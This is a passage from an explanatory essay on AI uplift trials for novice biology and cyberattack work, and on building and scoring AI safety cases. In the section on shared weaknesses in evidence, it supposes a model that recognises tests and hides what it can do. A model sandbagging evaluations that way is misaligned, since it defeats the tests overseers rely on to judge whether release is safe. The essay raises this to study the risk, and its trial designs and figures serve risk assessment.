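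### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that answers a dangerous question may still not be much help to the person who asked, although results on knowledge tests had suggested it would be. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and gave the other 76 access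 to the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how useful the models were rather than how often they refused. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
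|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (roughly 0.97–1.60) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The last row gives a credible interval from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing the data. Under that model, the probability that language models help is 85.5%. The Bayesian model treats the five tasks as a sample of laboratory work, and five is a small sample. People with access to language models also got further through the work. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those who succeeded at cell culture did so about six days sooner.

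Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested several tasks and because leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the randomisation.

### Why this does not show that models don't help

As in the breast-screening trial, the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean there was no effect. The interval for the main result runs from a quarter as many successes as in the internet group to 2.62 times as many, which at that group's rate would be a success rate of about 17%. Three more successes in the group with models would have changed the headline result from 21% fewer successes to 38% more.

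In Kaur's terms, the result gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.39 for the hypothesis that models double the success rate over the hypothesis that they make no difference. This ratio uses the underlying rate that fits the data best under each hypothesis. Someone who began with even odds on the two hypotheses should now give a doubling a probability of about 28%. That is some evidence against a doubling, but far from enough to rule it out.

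The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its planners had expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Supporting the claim that models give no meaningful help would take a non-inferiority test in reverse, with the margin set at the largest tolerable increase in success. Suppose that increase is by half, from 6% of people without a model to 9% with one. Even if models made no difference, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase. The real trial had 153 people and cost $1.9 million.

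Still, the interval rules out very large effects. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat found a fivefold increase in success, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The 2025 result excludes a fivefold increase for the people and models tested. METR reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. This seems reasonable if the reduction was modest.

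The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They were beginners, so the result provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist.

### Good answers on a screen

Novices do much better with models when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 people without much biological experience worked on eight sets of problems, some with models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with models. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

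The study's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The comparison with experts also needs some care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and only ten novices did most of the written tests.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, as in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

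*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, attributes more of the failures to the models. It looked at one task that begins with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who ordered materials for this task as ordering the right ones, but many had ordered several options and then used the wrong one. According to their notebooks, only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

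Some of those 27 other people might have failed anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of what better advice would have achieved. The finding still affects how long the trial's result remains useful, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a repeat with current models could find a much larger effect, but if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, the effect might stay small.

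The companies released four new leading models while the trial was running, according to METR. In the same source, one of the trial's senior authors suggests that researchers run such trials about twice a year and use them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model.

### The same question for cyberattacks

A trial of computer attacks had the same difficulty with hard tasks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave half of 157 people access to AI for a series of security exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study from the research institute RAND. Most differences in how often people completed a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people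 with technical training.

Hardly anyone completed the harder exercises with or without AI, and a test that almost everyone fails can't show much about whether AI made a difference. If none of 78 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. An increase from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 would be very worrying if thousands of people were trying, but a trial of this size would almost certainly miss it.

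Refusals affected this study more than the laboratory trial. Half of the participants with AI encountered at least one, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The results therefore apply to models together with their safeguards, and someone using a model without safeguards might get more help.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A developer whose model passes its refusal tests but whose user trial is inconclusive still has to decide whether to release the model. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that others can examine it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of attack". Evidence is a fact that people can check, such as a test result. An argument explains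 why the evidence supports the claim.

Engineers developed safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, which they design to a specification. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. If a company builds a product on somebody else's model, that model may also change without notice, so that the company's safety case no longer describes the system in use.

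*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about cyberattacks. Its main claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two narrower claims: that the model would not help attackers with known kinds of attack, and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Evidence like the RAND trial might support the first.

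Nobody can test a model for attacks that no one has thought of yet, so the argument about new kinds of attack relies on a quick response. In the example, the company would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. To do this, it must detect the attack within a day, revise its safety case, and shut the model down within a day of finding that the case no longer holds. The seven-day limit also assumes that no time passes between these steps, which is easy to overlook. Barrett and colleagues write such assumptions into the case as separate claims so that reviewers can challenge them.

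They add doubts, which specialists call defeaters, as a fourth part. A doubt can be that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. For example, attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anybody notices, which contradicts the claim about detection within a day. A successful shutdown drill is good evidence that staff know the procedure, but weak evidence that managers would follow it when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money.

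### Adding up the doubts

To put a number on the whole case, analysts first give each lowest-level claim a probability based on its evidence. For the three steps of the response, Barrett and colleagues use 60%, 90% and 80% as an illustration. All three have to be true, and there are two simple ways to combine them:

- multiply the probabilities: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43
- add up the doubts and subtract them from 1: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30

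Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success gives the right answer if the steps succeed or fail independently. Adding the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives a lower bound on the probability that every step succeeds, however the steps are related. This bound is exact only if no two doubts can be true at once. Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but with two independent doubts of 10% each, the chance that at least one is true is 19%, not 20%.

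This part of the case has seven components, including the assumptions, so small doubts about each add up quickly. Multiplying 95% confidence in each component gives 70% confidence overall. Reaching 95% overall requires 99.3% confidence in each, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

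### When the evidence shares a weakness

A developer can try to raise confidence in a claim by offering several pieces of evidence for it. Suppose refusal tests, ability tests and a review by outside experts each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly clear it is 1 in 1,000.

But suppose half of each test's errors have the same cause, which is that the model recognises the tests and hides what it can do, and the experts rely on what they see in testing. This happens 5% of the time and makes all three tests wrong at once. The chance that all three are wrong is then just over 5%, about fifty times the figure from multiplying their error rates. Separately written versions of flight software have the same problem when they all fail on the same difficult input.

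A shared weakness has the opposite effect when every part of an argument has to be true. If the same doubt is the reason each of the cyber case's seven components has only 95% confidence, the overall confidence is 95%, not the 70% that multiplying gives. An analyst who multiplies without considering how the parts could fail together can therefore be much too confident or much too pessimistic.

Barrett and colleagues recommend seeking diverse evidence, meaning results that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the earlier evidence. After a clean result on AdvBench, a clean result on a similar list of requests adds little. A laboratory trial may add more, because its participants ask questions that come up in real work, which a model would probably find harder to recognise as a test.

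They also distinguish the final confidence in a claim from how much the evidence added to it, because most of that confidence may predate any testing, as it can with aircraft software.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Someone has to estimate the probabilities of the argument's most basic claims. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the group was better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website.

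They then asked for the probability that various doubts about the cyber case were justified. Most of the answers were between 62% and 73%, and repeating the procedure ten times changed them by only a few points. This narrow spread measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy, like the run-to-run error bars on a benchmark score. Whatever roles they play, fifty copies of one model learned from the same text and can all make the same mistake, so they can't be treated as fifty independent experts.

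Most practitioners are sceptical of numbers from any source. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no view or were unclear. They also cite a review which found that such methods can produce implausible results and that their inventors had rarely tested them in controlled experiments. Even Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach used in the cyber example, think the overall figure means little in itself and should be used only for comparisons.

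Numbers seem most useful for comparing options. In the three-step response, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% lifts the product from 43% to 65%, while raising the middle step from 90% to 99% lifts it only to 48%. A developer with limited time should clearly work on detection, and that conclusion would hold even if the estimates had fairly large errors. A rule such as "release the model at 95%" is more sensitive to error, because a few small changes to the estimates at the bottom of the argument could move the total across that threshold.

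A figure of 95% is also easy to misread as a 5% chance of disaster. The chance may be lower, because an argument can be wrong about a model that turns out to be harmless, and the figure doesn't limit how much harm could result if the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated level, and argue for that directly. This at least makes the tolerated risk explicit, though the evidence for a very low probability would be subject to the limits that Kaur describes.

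A calculation can include only the doubts that someone has thought of. Developers who write a safety case for their own model want the case to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend having outsiders look for flaws in it. They cite an outside review in which reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident.
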